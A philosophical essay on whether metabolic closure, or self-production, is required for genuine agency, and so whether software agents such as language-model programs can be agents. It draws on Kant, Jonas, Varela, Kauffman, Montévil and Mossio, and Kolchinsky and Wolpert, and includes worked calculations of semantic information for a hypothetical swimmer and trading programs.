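# Does the requirement of metabolic closure exclude artificial agents from genuine agency?

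## What the criterion asks of an agent

A physical system is metabolically closed if it uses matter and energy from outside to rebuild its own working parts, as every free-living cell does. Some philosophers and theoretical biologists treat metabolic closure as a test of agency. They hold that only a system that produces and maintains itself acts in its own right, while a thermostat or a trading program gets its purposes from the people who built it or the observers who describe it. Whether the test excludes artificial agents, especially software, depends on its exact requirements and the reasons for accepting it.

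A bacterium swimming towards sugar senses changes in the sugar's concentration and adjusts its course by tumbling. The sugar it reaches supplies energy and material for rebuilding its membrane, its enzymes and the motors that drive its swimming. A language-model agent is a program that calls a large language model in a loop, with memory and tools, to carry out tasks over many steps. Such a program might run an online shop from a rented server, comparing suppliers, setting prices and answering complaints. Its behaviour is much more intricate than the bacterium's, but its sales do not repair the hardware it runs on. A factory made its processor, a hosting company cools and replaces the machine, and the grid powers it.

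In *Molecular autonomous agents*, the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman (2003) started from the same bacterium. Everyone says that it is going to get food, and so that it acts on its own behalf, although it is only a physical system. Kauffman asked what a physical system must be for that description to fit. His question concerns genuine agency, which a system has in its own right rather than through observers' descriptions or its makers' purposes. Consciousness and moral status are separate matters. In a text that Metanexus published as *Investigations*, Kauffman remarks that people describe the bacterium this way "without attributing consciousness". A system might act for itself without feeling anything, and deciding whether a program is an agent does not settle whether anyone could wrong it.

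### Open to matter and energy, closed in organisation

A system is in equilibrium when nothing in it changes any further on its own, as when coffee has cooled to room temperature or ink has spread evenly through water. A far-from-equilibrium system maintains differences that would otherwise even out, such as the difference in salt concentration between the inside and outside of a cell. An isolated system, which exchanges neither matter nor energy with its surroundings, can only move towards equilibrium, because by the second law of thermodynamics its entropy (roughly, how far its energy and matter have spread out) never falls. To stay away from equilibrium, a system has to take in usable energy and release it as heat and waste. Kauffman concludes that agents can exist only among systems that are displaced from equilibrium and supplied with energy, because an isolated system performs no work.

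Openness of this kind is common. A pan of water on a stove forms convection currents that last as long as the heat stays on. A candle flame even helps to sustain itself, because its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it. *Life as Plasmas* (Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on which material systems could be candidates for life, treats this sort of driven order as necessary for life but far from sufficient. Following the philosopher Mark Bickhard, it points out that a bacterium can alter its own dynamics to reach a better environment, whereas a flame cannot. A running server is also an open system, since it turns electricity into heat. The criterion therefore has to rely on closure to separate the bacterium from the program.

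Closure here means that the parts of a system depend on one another in a circle, though matter and energy still flow through the system. A constraint is a structure, such as an enzyme or a pipe, that channels a process without wearing out on the time scale of that process. A system has closure of constraints when each of its constraints depends for its upkeep on processes that other constraints in the system channel.

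Kauffman traces part of such a circle through a cell. The cell uses energy to make lipid molecules, which assemble into a membrane. Two small molecules that can react with each other in three different ways enter the membrane, which changes the energy barriers to each reaction. An enzyme, which the cell also used energy to build, speeds up only one of the three. A product of that reaction diffuses to a channel in the membrane and opens it, letting ions in. Energy that follows a constrained path does work, and some of that work builds further constraints, until the cell has made a rough copy of itself, but the whole sequence would soon stop in a sealed container.

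### A short history of the idea

Kant described the circle in the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), long before the chemistry was known. He proposed that a thing exists as a natural purpose if it is "both cause and effect of itself". His example is a tree, which produces other trees of its kind and grows by turning outside matter into a substance it makes itself. The tree also produces the leaves that keep it alive, and stripping them repeatedly kills it. In a watch, one wheel moves another but does not make it, and the watch neither replaces lost parts nor repairs itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* separates two conditions for a natural purpose. The watch meets the condition that each part is there only through its relation to the whole, but not the condition that the parts produce one another's form.

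Kant held that the concept of a natural purpose is regulative, a guide for human beings who study organisms, and he did not claim that it describes nature as it is in itself. Later users of the passage do not always keep this reservation. Kauffman credits Kant with having seen the same thing long ago, but adopts the description without the reservation. The claim that closure in fact makes a system an agent needs more support than Kant offered.

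In one of the *Didactic Letters to Lore Jonas, 1944*, the philosopher Hans Jonas described life as an organising form that has itself for a goal and is never identical with the matter that makes it up. Di Paolo's review of Jonas's *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) sets out the developed view. An organism must keep exchanging its matter, so it has a need that a stone does not. It also has a kind of freedom, because no particular batch of matter is essential to it. Metabolism thereby divides the surroundings into what bears on the organism's survival and what does not, and Jonas located the origin of value in this division. On this view, a goal-seeking machine falls short because its purposes come from elsewhere and have no effect on how it is constituted.

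Jonas bases this partly on first-person experience. He held that people know concern from the inside because they are living bodies themselves. This argument is unlikely to persuade a reader who doubts that a bacterium has an inner perspective. Di Paolo also points out that Jonas does not explain whether later forms of life, such as animals that move about, create values that metabolism did not already contain. If they do, a system without metabolism might also have purposes of its own, a possibility Di Paolo leaves open.

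In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the term autopoiesis for a system that continuously produces its own components and boundary. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) apply this idea to machines in *Autonomy*, a review of what researchers mean by that word. They take the phrase "by constitution non-autonomous" from a 1974 paper by Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe, and use it for things whose origin and persistence as units are unrelated to how they operate. If autonomy means self-constitution, the phrase covers every robot that existed in 2007 and most or all artificial agents. Being artificial does not by itself make a system non-autonomous, since Varela wrote in 1979 that people could in principle make autopoietic systems at will.

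Varela loosened the idea in the same 1979 book. He argued that every autonomous system is organisationally closed, but that this only requires its processes to depend on and regenerate one another, not to physically build and break down components. Metabolic closure is therefore the narrower condition. This matters because a network of computational processes might conceivably be organisationally closed.

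Robert Rosen, a mathematical biologist, gave a stricter version in 1991. As Hinrichs and colleagues report it, an organism must be "closed to efficient causation", meaning that whatever brings about a change inside it, such as an enzyme, must itself be a product of the organism. This requirement is separate from Rosen's claims about what computers can do. In Hinrichs and colleagues' laboratory example, charged dust grains in an ionised gas can settle into helical strings, which channel the flow of ions that holds the grains together. They count this as closure of constraints, but the strings fail Rosen's standard because the experimenter's voltage supply drives the flow. If the strings do count as closed, then software can't be excluded merely because its electricity comes from outside.

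Kauffman defines an autonomous agent as a system that reproduces itself and performs at least one thermodynamic work cycle. A work cycle couples a process that runs by itself to one that does not, as when hot gas drives a piston out and something then has to push the piston back. In his chemical example, a strand of DNA six units long joins two three-unit pieces into a new copy of itself. The splitting of an energy-rich molecule, pyrophosphate, drives the copying past the point where it would otherwise settle, and light supplies the energy to restore the pyrophosphate. A chemist had made the self-copying strand by 1986, but the coupled system existed only as a set of equations, which behaved as Kauffman described.

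Kauffman's definition differs slightly from metabolic closure. A mule feeds and repairs itself but leaves no offspring, so it meets the requirement of metabolic closure but not Kauffman's definition. Kauffman acknowledges that he is stipulating a definition. He writes that definitions are useful or useless, never true or false, and concedes that his crosses the gap between fact and value by definition. Such a definition may organise research well, but it cannot show that a system outside it is not an agent.

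### Two requirements that organisms meet together

Two demands, metabolic closure and dependence on success, recur in this history, often under one name. Dependence on success means that a system's continued existence depends on how well its own activity goes. A system can meet either demand without the other, but a bacterium in the wild meets both, since it must find sugar to keep rebuilding itself. The 1974 phrase also combines them, by referring to both a system's coming into being and its continued existence.

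| | Survival turns on how well it acts | Survival does not turn on how well it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilds its own parts | A bacterium in a pond, which starves if it fails to find sugar | A cell in a broth that a technician keeps constant |
| Does not rebuild its own parts | A program that its operator switches off when it stops earning | A program on a server whose bill someone pays regardless |

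The cell in the broth is surrounded by food, so it survives however well it swims, or even if it does not swim at all, and it goes on making membrane and enzymes as before. It still dies if its chemistry fails, so it remains precarious in the sense that its parts decay and it ends unless its activity keeps renewing them. But its survival no longer depends on anything it does in its surroundings. Someone who counts metabolism itself as activity will say that no cell belongs in the top right-hand box, and will then have to explain why internal chemistry is something the cell does and not merely something that happens in it.

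The earning program is the opposite case. Its operator pays the hosting bill from the program's earnings and deletes the program when the balance reaches zero. The operator has to delete every copy. Hinrichs and colleagues stress that anyone can suspend a simulation indefinitely, whereas their dust strings dissolve as soon as the flow stops, and a program that survives as a file on a disk looks more paused than dead. If every copy is deleted, the program's existence did depend on its success, but it still never produced any part of the machine that ran it.

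Making software mortal therefore does not give it metabolic closure, and proving that software lacks closure does not show that it has nothing to lose by performing badly. If an account grounds an agent's goals in its having something to lose, the agent must fall in the left-hand column of the table. If it grounds them in self-production, the agent must fall in the top row.

### Making oneself and acting without supervision

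Engineers who call a robot autonomous usually make neither demand. Froese and colleagues call the engineers' notion behavioural autonomy, which is a capacity for stable or flexible interaction with an environment, no matter who or what gave the system its identity. Some researchers they review require only that a machine work without continual human intervention, or that it carry its power supply and computing on board. Others require it to satisfy goals, which one of them defines loosely enough to include a thermostat. A constitutively autonomous system, by contrast, makes itself into the distinct thing it is.

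Machines meet the behavioural notion of autonomy so easily that Froese and colleagues warn it could become meaningless, while the constitutive notion is more precise but applies to little besides organisms. They propose treating the two as separate dimensions. Behavioural autonomy comes in degrees. Varela held that constitutive autonomy does not, since a system is either autopoietic or not, though Bickhard allows for degrees in how far a system contributes to its own persistence. If the shop program ran for a month without supervision, it would rank high on the behavioural dimension but still at zero on the constitutive one. Even large improvements in unsupervised work are therefore no evidence that software has begun to make itself.

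Froese and colleagues also describe a shortcut that is easy to mistake for constitutive autonomy. The cognitive scientist Randall Beer studies model agents by assuming that they exist and specifying the conditions that would destroy them as a limit on their behaviour. Such an agent is constitutively autonomous "by definition only". A modeller who gives a simulated creature an energy level and removes the creature at zero has done much the same, because the modeller has supplied the creature's apparent dependence on success.

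### The exclusion argument

The exclusion argument concerns constitutive autonomy. Its premises are that agency requires metabolic closure and that software lacks it, and its conclusion is that software is not an agent. Defenders of the first premise usually argue that agency requires intrinsic norms, which are standards of success or failure that arise from a system's own organisation and not from a designer or user, and that such norms require metabolic closure.

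1. A system has genuine agency only if it has intrinsic norms.
2. A system has intrinsic norms only if it has metabolic closure.
3. A running program does not rebuild the physical parts on which its running depends.
4. A system that does not rebuild those parts lacks metabolic closure.
5. Therefore a running program does not have genuine agency.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject a premise. Those who define agency by what a system does, or by how well observers can predict its behavior by attributing goals to it, reject premise 1.

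The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which faces three objections. The first is that a habit, or another self-sustaining pattern of perception and action, could set its own standards without metabolism. The second is that a program that must earn money to keep running has something to lose, which may be enough to give it such standards. The third applies to organisms as well. Even if a system would cease to exist if it did badly, it is not obvious why that makes survival its goal. Someone who raises this objection need not think that software is an agent, only that metabolic closure does not explain why a bacterium is one.

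Premise 3 describes software as it runs today, and a machine that made and replaced its own components would be an exception. The dispute over premise 4 is about how much outside help a system can receive and still count as closed. Many parasites take far more than food from their hosts, and if they still count as closed, a critic can ask why bought power and hardware should disqualify a program. Other critics suggest that the parts a program must rebuild are its own code and data, and some programs can do that.

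Hinrichs and colleagues defend a similar exclusion of software, although their subject is life and consciousness more than agency. They ran a "soup" of self-replicating programs and detected a signature of heredity in it, but they set its physical closure at zero, without measuring it, because it runs on a computer. They did try to measure closure in two other systems, a model of convection in a heated fluid and a model of a self-maintaining chemical pattern. Two of their three measures separated the systems in the opposite direction from what they had predicted, the third barely separated them, and they do not claim to have measured a difference. Their exclusion of software therefore rests on their definition of closure alone.

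## Stating closure and dependence on success precisely

A petrol engine performs thousands of work cycles a minute, but none of that work makes or repairs a cylinder. Closure requires more than work cycles, because some of the work must also rebuild the structures that made it possible. An exact definition must specify what counts as such a structure, when one structure depends on another, and when these dependences form a circle. Dependence on success needs a separate measure.

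### Work that rebuilds its own channels

Following the chemist Peter Atkins, Kauffman (2022), in *Is There a Fourth Law for Non-Ergodic Systems*, defines work as the constrained release of energy into a few degrees of freedom, the independent ways in which things can move. He uses a cannon as an example. When gunpowder burns in the open, the hot gas expands in all directions, and the energy released by the powder soon spreads through the air as heat. A cannon barrel closed at one end constrains the gas to expand only along the bore, so it drives out the ball.

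Making the barrel also took work. Somebody had to melt the metal, cast it and bore it out, and these steps needed furnaces, moulds and drills to channel the work. Kauffman summarises this as "No constraint, no work. No work, often, no constraint". The word "often" allows for constraints that form without work, such as a membrane that assembles itself from loose lipids. Firing a cannon does not make new barrels, whereas the work done in a cell rebuilds the constraints that channel it.

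Kauffman and Roli (2024), in *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition*, describe a simple circle of three constraints. Constraint A channels the energy released in one process to build B. B channels a second process that builds C, and C channels a third that builds A. In a car, by contrast, fuel explodes, pistons move and wheels turn, but nothing in the sequence produces a piston.

Kauffman and Roli's laboratory example is a set of nine peptides (short chains of amino acids) that the chemist Gonen Ashkenasy built. Each peptide holds two fragments of the next one in position so that they bond, and the ninth does the same for the first. No peptide makes itself, and the fragments come from outside the set. Kauffman and Roli count this as closure of constraints, although the set has no membrane, does not move and senses nothing. Their definition of life also requires a spatial boundary.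 Someone who holds that closure is necessary for agency can likewise require more than closure before calling the set of peptides an agent.

*The Kinetic Basis of Self-Organized Pattern Formation* (2014) describes the cycle more loosely, as the use of work to regenerate "at least some of the constraints" that make work possible. A test of agency needs a stricter condition, because "some" covers anything from a machine that oils its own bearings to a cell that replaces nearly all its proteins.

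### Constraints, dependence and closure

Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, supply a stricter account. They start from a process that turns A into B and choose a time scale, written τ, which is the characteristic time that the process takes. A structure C is a constraint on the process at τ if it meets two conditions:

1. The process yields B differently with C than without it.
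2. The features of C that make this difference come through the process unchanged at τ.

An enzyme meets both conditions. It speeds up a reaction and, although it binds to the reacting molecules along the way, returns to its original form by the end. It decays over longer periods, so it is a constraint only at the time scale of the reaction. Blood vessels also qualify. They carry oxygen, which would otherwise spread by diffusion, to the neighbourhood of every cell, and their shape stays the same during the journey.

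On this definition, a constraint adds no matter or energy to the process it channels. Montévil and Mossio apply this to the heart, which seems to push energy into the blood, by separating its architecture from the chemical energy stored in its muscle cells. The architecture is the constraint, because it turns that energy into the motion of blood and is still there after the beat. The chemical energy belongs to the process, because each beat uses some of it up. By the same reasoning, the sugar that a bacterium burns and the electricity that a server consumes are not constraints.

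Constraints wear out eventually, and something has to repair or replace them. One constraint depends on another when the second guides a process that produces the features the first needs to work. Enzymes depend in this way on ribosomes, the cell's protein-building machinery, and on messenger RNA, which carries the sequence to build. Both guide the enzyme's production without being used up by it.

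Dependence is direct when no later process contributes to the feature in question. A protein may need helper molecules to reach its working shape after a ribosome has strung it together. Its shape then depends directly on the helpers and only indirectly on the messenger RNA, while the number of copies depends on the RNA directly. Montévil and Mossio want closure to mark out tightly integrated systems, so they build directness into the definition. A set of constraints is closed if it meets three conditions:

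1. Each member depends directly on at least one other member.
2. At least one other member depends, directly or indirectly, on each member.
3. The set does not split into two separate closed sets.

A closed system can still need something from outside. Suppose that three constraints maintain one another. A fourth helps to produce one of the three but does not depend on any of them, and a fifth depends on the three but does not help to produce them. Only the first three form a closed set. The fourth is an external constraint, and Montévil and Mossio expect every closed system to depend on some external constraints, since closure always holds relative to surrounding conditions that the system does not produce.

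A cycle of events is not enough for closure either. In the water cycle, rain feeds rivers, rivers fill the sea, and the sea evaporates into clouds that bring rain. Each stage turns into the next, and none channels another while itself staying unchanged. The ground and the sun channel these processes from outside, so Montévil and Mossio class the water cycle as a cycle of processes without closure of constraints.

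Some constraints act faster than the process that produces them. An enzyme, for example, can complete a reaction in much less time than the cell took to build the enzyme. Other constraints act more slowly. Alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme involved in hardening bone, takes less time to make than the bone takes to mineralise. Montévil and Mossio argue that their definition requires a closed system to contain both kinds of dependence, since the time scales cannot lengthen at every step round a circle. An observer can therefore see closure only by following the system for long enough to include both its fast reactions and its slow repairs.

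Montévil and Mossio leave open whether closure is necessary and sufficient for life, and the further claim that agency requires closure needs its own defence. Their definition is also one of several. *Closure, causal* reports that theoretical biologists increasingly agree that closure is important but have not settled on one definition.

### A flame, a bacterium and a thermostat

The definitions give different results for three systems that all keep something steady. The table lists some of the constraints in each.

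| System | Constraint | What it channels | What produces it | What in the system depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candle flame | Wick | Melted wax, up to the flame | The candle maker | The draught |
| Candle flame | Draught of rising air | Oxygen, into the flame | Heat from the burning wax | Nothing that is clearly a constraint |
| Bacterium | Enzymes | Chemical reactions | Ribosomes and messenger RNA | Membrane, ribosomes, other enzymes |
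| Bacterium | Ribosomes | The joining of amino acids into proteins | Enzymes and older ribosomes | Every enzyme, pump and motor |
| Bacterium | Membrane and its pumps | Molecules entering and leaving | Enzymes that make lipids, and ribosomes | The enzymes and ribosomes inside |
| Bacterium | Swimming motors | A flow of ions, into rotation | Ribosomes | The other constraints, if food is scarce |
| Thermostat | Temperature-sensitive metal strip | Current that switches the boiler | A factory | The pipes, in a hard frost |
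| Thermostat | Boiler and pipes | Heat, into the room | A factory and an installer | Nothing |

The bacterium is the clearest case of closure. In *Adaptivity*, Barandiaran and Moreno (2008) trace one of a cell's loops through active transport, in which pumps use energy to move substances across the membrane. The pumps keep concentrations inside the cell at levels that let certain reactions run fast enough, and the network of those reactions produces the membrane that holds the pumps. The pond's water and temperature remain external.

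A thermostat has no such circle of dependence. Its metal strip bends as the room cools, completes a circuit and starts the boiler. In a hard winter the warm room might also keep the heating pipes from bursting, so one constraint would depend on another for its upkeep. But neither the pipes nor the boiler makes or repairs the strip, which comes from a factory, so the dependence is not closed. Organisms and some artefacts can both hold a temperature steady, and Montévil and Mossio introduce closure partly because that capacity does not distinguish them.

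The flame is harder to classify. It melts its own fuel and drives the draught that brings in fresh oxygen. But the candle maker produced the wick, and the flame slowly destroys it. That leaves the draught and the hot zone where the wax vapour burns. Each sustains the other, so if both are constraints, they might form a closed set of two. The hot zone probably fails the second condition, though, because it gives energy to the wax and its burning gas is used and replaced from one instant to the next. Someone could answer that the shape of the flame persists even though the gas does not, much as the architecture of the heart persists from beat to beat.

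Theorists disagree about cases of this kind. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, consider closure outside biology highly unlikely, but say it is controversial whether self-organising physical systems achieve some simpler form of self-determination. Barandiaran and Moreno grant whirlpools and hurricanes a minimal identity, because the large-scale pattern helps hold together the small movements that compose it. They add that such systems are too simple to interact with their surroundings in any distinctive way. Hinrichs and colleagues say closure begins between the flame and the cell, but they also count their dust strings as closed, and a dust string is arguably closer to a flame than to a cell.

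*A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) uses similar examples to argue against theories that identify agency with the pursuit of a stable state. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour. If an observer may ascribe agency to any system that tends toward some state, nothing distinguishes a standard that the system generates from one that a user has imposed. Closure offers a way to draw that distinction, because the parts of the bacterium that steer it are also among the parts that the steering maintains.

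A bacterium's closed set can also change with its surroundings. In a pond with little food, the rest of the cell depends indirectly on the swimming motors, because the cell would run out of material for repairs if it couldn't swim. In a rich broth, the ribosomes still build the motors, but nothing else in the cell depends on them, so the motors drop out of the closed set. The enzymes, ribosomes and membrane go on maintaining one another.

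### Measuring what information is worth

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, offer a way to measure how much a system's survival depends on its interactions with its environment. They divide the world into the system and its environment and follow both for a chosen period, which they also write as τ. At the start, the two may be correlated, as when a food-hoarding bird's memory matches the places where it has hidden its food. Mutual information measures this correlation as the number of bits by which knowing the state of one side reduces uncertainty about the other, whether or not the correlation is useful.

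To bring use in, Kolchinsky and Wolpert add a viability function, a number that expresses how far the system still exists at the end of the period. Their main choice is negative entropy:

V = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the system is in state x at time τ, and the sum runs over all its possible states. V has its highest value, zero, when the system is certain to be in one particular state, and it falls as the probability spreads over more states. This function is chosen because very few arrangements of an organism's atoms amount to a living organism, so if the probability is spread widely, little of it can fall on those few. If an analyst can specify which states count as surviving, the probability of being in one of them is an alternative viability function.

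The next step is a counterfactual intervention. The analyst leaves the possible states of the system and the environment as frequent as they were, but pairs them at random, so that the system's state no longer carries any information about its surroundings. Both versions then run forward to τ. The difference between their final viabilities is the value of the information:

value of information = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

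Three of Kolchinsky and Wolpert's examples illustrate this. Moving rocks to other fields hardly changes their chance of crumbling within a year, so information has almost no value for a rock. The same is true of a hurricane, even though a steady flow of energy keeps it going. After an hour, a hurricane moved to another stretch of warm sea under cool air is about as intact as one left in place. Birds moved to unfamiliar forests cannot find their food stores and die more often, so information has high value for them. The value can also be negative, as it is for a mutant bacterium that senses food correctly but swims away from it, and would do better if it sensed nothing.

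Semantic information, in their sense, is the part of the mutual information that makes a causal difference to viability. The analyst measures it by trying partial scramblings, which merge some states of the environment so that the system can no longer distinguish them. The amount of semantic information is the smallest number of bits that such a scrambling can preserve without changing viability at all. For example, if a system has 1,001 bits of information about its surroundings, of which 1 bit gives the location of food and 1,000 have no bearing on its survival, it has 1 bit of semantic information.

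In their simulation, an agent is in the middle of a row of five positions, with food at one of them. The agent has complete information about the food's location, about 2.32 bits. But it can eat from a neighbouring position, so it makes no difference whether the food is in the middle or one step to either side. Merging those three possibilities leaves the agent no worse off and reduces the information to about 1.37 bits, so roughly 60% of its original information is semantic.

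These figures concern stored information, which the system already has at the start. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define a second version for information that a system acquires over time, as a bacterium does when it keeps sampling the sugar around it. For that version, they keep the starting conditions unchanged and scramble the flow of information from the environment to the system at each step.

### A constructed example

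In an invented example, a swimmer's food lies to its left or right with equal probability. Its sensor indicates the correct side 90% of the time, and the swimmer always goes to the side indicated. It survives with probability 0.95 if it finds the food and 0.10 if it does not. The viability function is the swimmer's probability of survival.

With the sensor working, the swimmer's chance of survival is:

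0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.865

Scrambling leaves the sensor pointing left half the time and right half the time, but without any relation to the food. The swimmer then finds the food half the time:

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.525

The loss of viability is 0.34. A perfect sensor would carry 1 bit, because the two sides are equally likely. Errors in 10% of cases leave about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so this sensor carries about 0.53 bits. The only partial scrambling available merges left with right, which would remove all the information and lower survival, so all 0.53 bits are semantic information. If the swimmer also detected without error whether the sky was cloudy, and cloud was equally likely to be present or absent and had no effect on survival, it would hold about 1.53 bits, of which 0.53 would still be semantic.

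The swimmer's case contrasts with that of a program that has to choose which of two products to stock. Each product is equally likely to be the one in demand, and the program's market data indicate the right one 90% of the time. Someone pays the hosting bill regardless of what the program chooses, so it survives the period with probability 0.99 either way. Scrambling the data would lower its sales but leave its survival probability at 0.99, so although the original data carry 0.53 bits about demand, none of that is semantic information.

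A second program does the same job for an operator who pays according to its results. It keeps running with probability 0.95 after a right choice and 0.10 after a wrong one, so the calculation is the same as for the swimmer. If it doesn't keep running, the operator deletes every copy.

| Constructed system | Survival with information | Survival when scrambled | Loss | Closed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
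| Swimmer that makes its own parts | 0.865 | 0.525 | 0.34 | Yes |
| The same swimmer in a rich broth | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | Yes |
| Program whose bill is always paid | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | No |
| Program paid by results | 0.865 | 0.525 | 0.34 | No |

The measure gives the same score to the swimmer and the program paid by results, although only the swimmer rebuilds its parts. It gives the swimmer in the broth a score of zero, although that swimmer is still closed. So the measure can detect dependence on success but not closure. The calculation does not depend on whether the thing that survives is made of lipids or stored code, or on who produced it.

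The measure can fail even to detect dependence on success. A swimmer that moves at random to reach food would die if it stopped, but scrambling would not harm it because it has no information to lose. A score of zero therefore does not prove that a system's activity is irrelevant to its survival.

A positive score for stored information can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose a gardener keeps iron tools in a dry shed and leaves plastic ones outside. If the gardener placed the tools at random, some of the iron ones would rust away, so the correlation between tools and places helps preserve the tools even though they did nothing to bring it about. Kolchinsky and Wolpert allow that an external agent may have done the work of setting up such a correlation. Their measure of information acquired over time gives the tools a score of zero, because an iron tool that always lies in a dry shed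 acquires no new information from its surroundings.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a physical system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a large amount of semantic information. By that definition, the program paid by results is an agent to the same degree as the swimmer, and the program whose bill is always paid is not an agent at all. Defenders of metabolic closure would reject the first conclusion. Since the program has exactly as much at stake as the swimmer on this measure, they have to argue that having something at stake counts only in a system that makes itself.

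### What the analyst has to choose

To compute any of these scores, an analyst must first decide where the system's boundary lies, how long to follow the system and what counts as its continued existence, and each of these choices can reverse the verdict.

The boundary is especially uncertain for software. If "the program" means one running copy, deletion ends it, and the loss is still 0.34. If it means the code, and the operator keeps a backup that will run again elsewhere, the code survives whether the program chooses well or badly, so the loss is zero. An analyst could also include the operator within the boundary. An operator with other income would carry on after a product line failed, so this larger system might lose very little.

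The time scale has a similar effect. If the operator reviews results only at the end of each month, scrambling the program's data makes no difference to its survival over the first week but a large difference over five weeks. The program whose bill is always paid may also seem secure because the test is short, since a patron who pays without question this year may check the accounts next year. The time scale matters for organisms too, since a bacterium deprived of its senses for a second is in no danger. For human beings, Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest periods between about 100 milliseconds, the fastest reaction time, and 100 years.

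The choice of viability function can even determine whether information counts as beneficial or harmful. Suppose that an organism has only two states, alive and dead, and that information raises its chance of survival from 0.10 to 0.50. Measured by survival probability, it has gained 0.40. But the outcome is now as uncertain as possible, and the organism's entropy has risen from about 0.47 bits to 1 bit, so the same information is harmful when measured by negative entropy. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that a system can have low entropy and still be unlikely to survive. The problem does not arise in their simulation because they assign death a high entropy. That is realistic for an organism, whose atoms scatter after it dies, but less so for software. A memory erased to all zeros is in a single, perfectly ordered state, so an analyst who measured a machine's viability by the negative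 entropy of its memory contents would count deletion as a gain.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert admit that the viability function comes from the scientist, not the system, which resembles the fault they find in theories that assign a system its goals from outside. They answer that a viability function, unlike a goal, should apply to anything from a rock to a galaxy, that continued existence is a precondition of almost any goal, and that it may be possible to derive the function from the system's own dynamics. The first two points make the function a fair way to compare systems, but they do not show that doing well on it matters to the system, and the derivation is still only a proposal.

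They suggest choosing the boundary, time scale and starting conditions more objectively, by searching for the choices that maximize the amount or the value of semantic information. This could pick out agents automatically in a mass of physical data. It would also test every system under the conditions most favourable to calling it an agent, so the program paid by results would always be tested over a period that included the operator's review.

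Closure leaves the analyst less freedom in drawing the system's boundary, because the circle of dependences is supposed to fix it. Constraints inside the circle belong to the system, and all others belong to its surroundings. In practice nobody has a complete list of an organism's constraints, so Montévil and Mossio advise ascribing closure only to the largest set of mutually dependent constraints in the available description. The heart and the lungs maintain each other, for example, but they belong to a larger circle, so only the whole organism counts as closed. For organisms that maintain one another, Montévil and Mossio propose counting the dependences inside a gradually expanding volume of space. The count should climb quickly until the volume contains one whole organism and then level off, which shows where that organism ends.

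Here too, the analyst must choose a time scale. A bacterium replaces very little of itself in a single second, so a description of that second would include constraints but hardly any of the repairs that connect them. The analyst also has to decide what to list as a constraint. Whether a flame has one constraint of its own making or two depends on whether its hot zone is a structure or only burning gas. For a language-model agent, the analyst would have to decide whether to list both the stored code and the processor.

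## The case for excluding software

The case for excluding software starts from ordinary judgements about when something acts. A person who dives off a cliff and a person who slips off it fall in nearly the same way, but only the diver has done something. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde use cases like this in *Defining Agency* (2009) to argue that whether a system is an agent depends on how it is organised, and that its movements do not settle the question. If they are right, skilled behaviour alone could never make the shop program an agent.

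### Three conditions for agency

Engineers' definitions of an agent often rely on the very words that need explaining. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook on AI counts as an agent anything that an observer can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. It does not say what turns a movement into an action. Barandiaran and colleagues compared several such definitions and found a common core, a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in a particular environment. They derive three conditions from it:

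1. Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings, without an observer to draw the line.
2. Interactional asymmetry: the system is an active source of its interaction with the environment.
3. Normativity: the system regulates that interaction by norms of its own, so it can succeed or fail.

A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. A robot's parts are at least bolted together, but its designer still decides what counts as the robot working properly. Barandiaran and colleagues take from Jonas the argument that something must mark itself off from its surroundings, as a cell does by making its own membrane. People give an artefact its identity, and if their own identity also came from observers, those observers would need further observers, without end. But this regress shows only that some system must individuate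 itself. A robot could get its identity from its builders, who are living bodies, and the regress would stop with them. The requirement that an agent individuate itself is more convincing to someone who already accepts that genuine agency must belong to a system in its own right.

Asymmetry is harder to define. An agent might be the side that supplies the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and is still flying somewhere. It might be the side with more statistical influence over events, but during the fall the environment has most of the influence over the diver too. Barandiaran and colleagues settle on a weaker idea, modulation, which they express in three equations (in slightly simplified notation):

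dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S), during an interval T, where p is part of Q

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical, since the agent and the environment each change in response to both states. The third breaks the symmetry, because for a time the agent changes some of the conditions. The diver's legs change one condition, contact with the ground, and gravity then pulls the diver down. The same leg movement in the middle of a field would produce only a hop, so whether it is a dive depends on the context as well as the muscles.

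Normativity rules out movements that come from an agent's body without being its actions. A tremor caused by Parkinson's disease starts in the person's own nervous system and uses the person's own energy, but it does not answer to any norm of the person's. Barandiaran and colleagues apply the three conditions to five cases:

| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
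| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the flow benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten kept warm by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

They then describe a kind of organisation that would meet all three conditions. It is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the rest. The network needs certain conditions in its environment, and it alters its dealings with that environment in ways that help keep some of its own processes going. Its norms come from the ways it can fail to maintain itself.

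This definition does not mention chemistry. Barandiaran and colleagues list patterns of brain activity, loops of perception and action, and social habits among the processes that might form such a network. They say that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. They therefore reject premise 2 of the exclusion argument, that intrinsic norms require metabolic closure, even though others who would exclude software often cite their conditions. Anyone who uses those conditions against software has to show that it lacks every kind of self-sustaining network, not just a metabolism.

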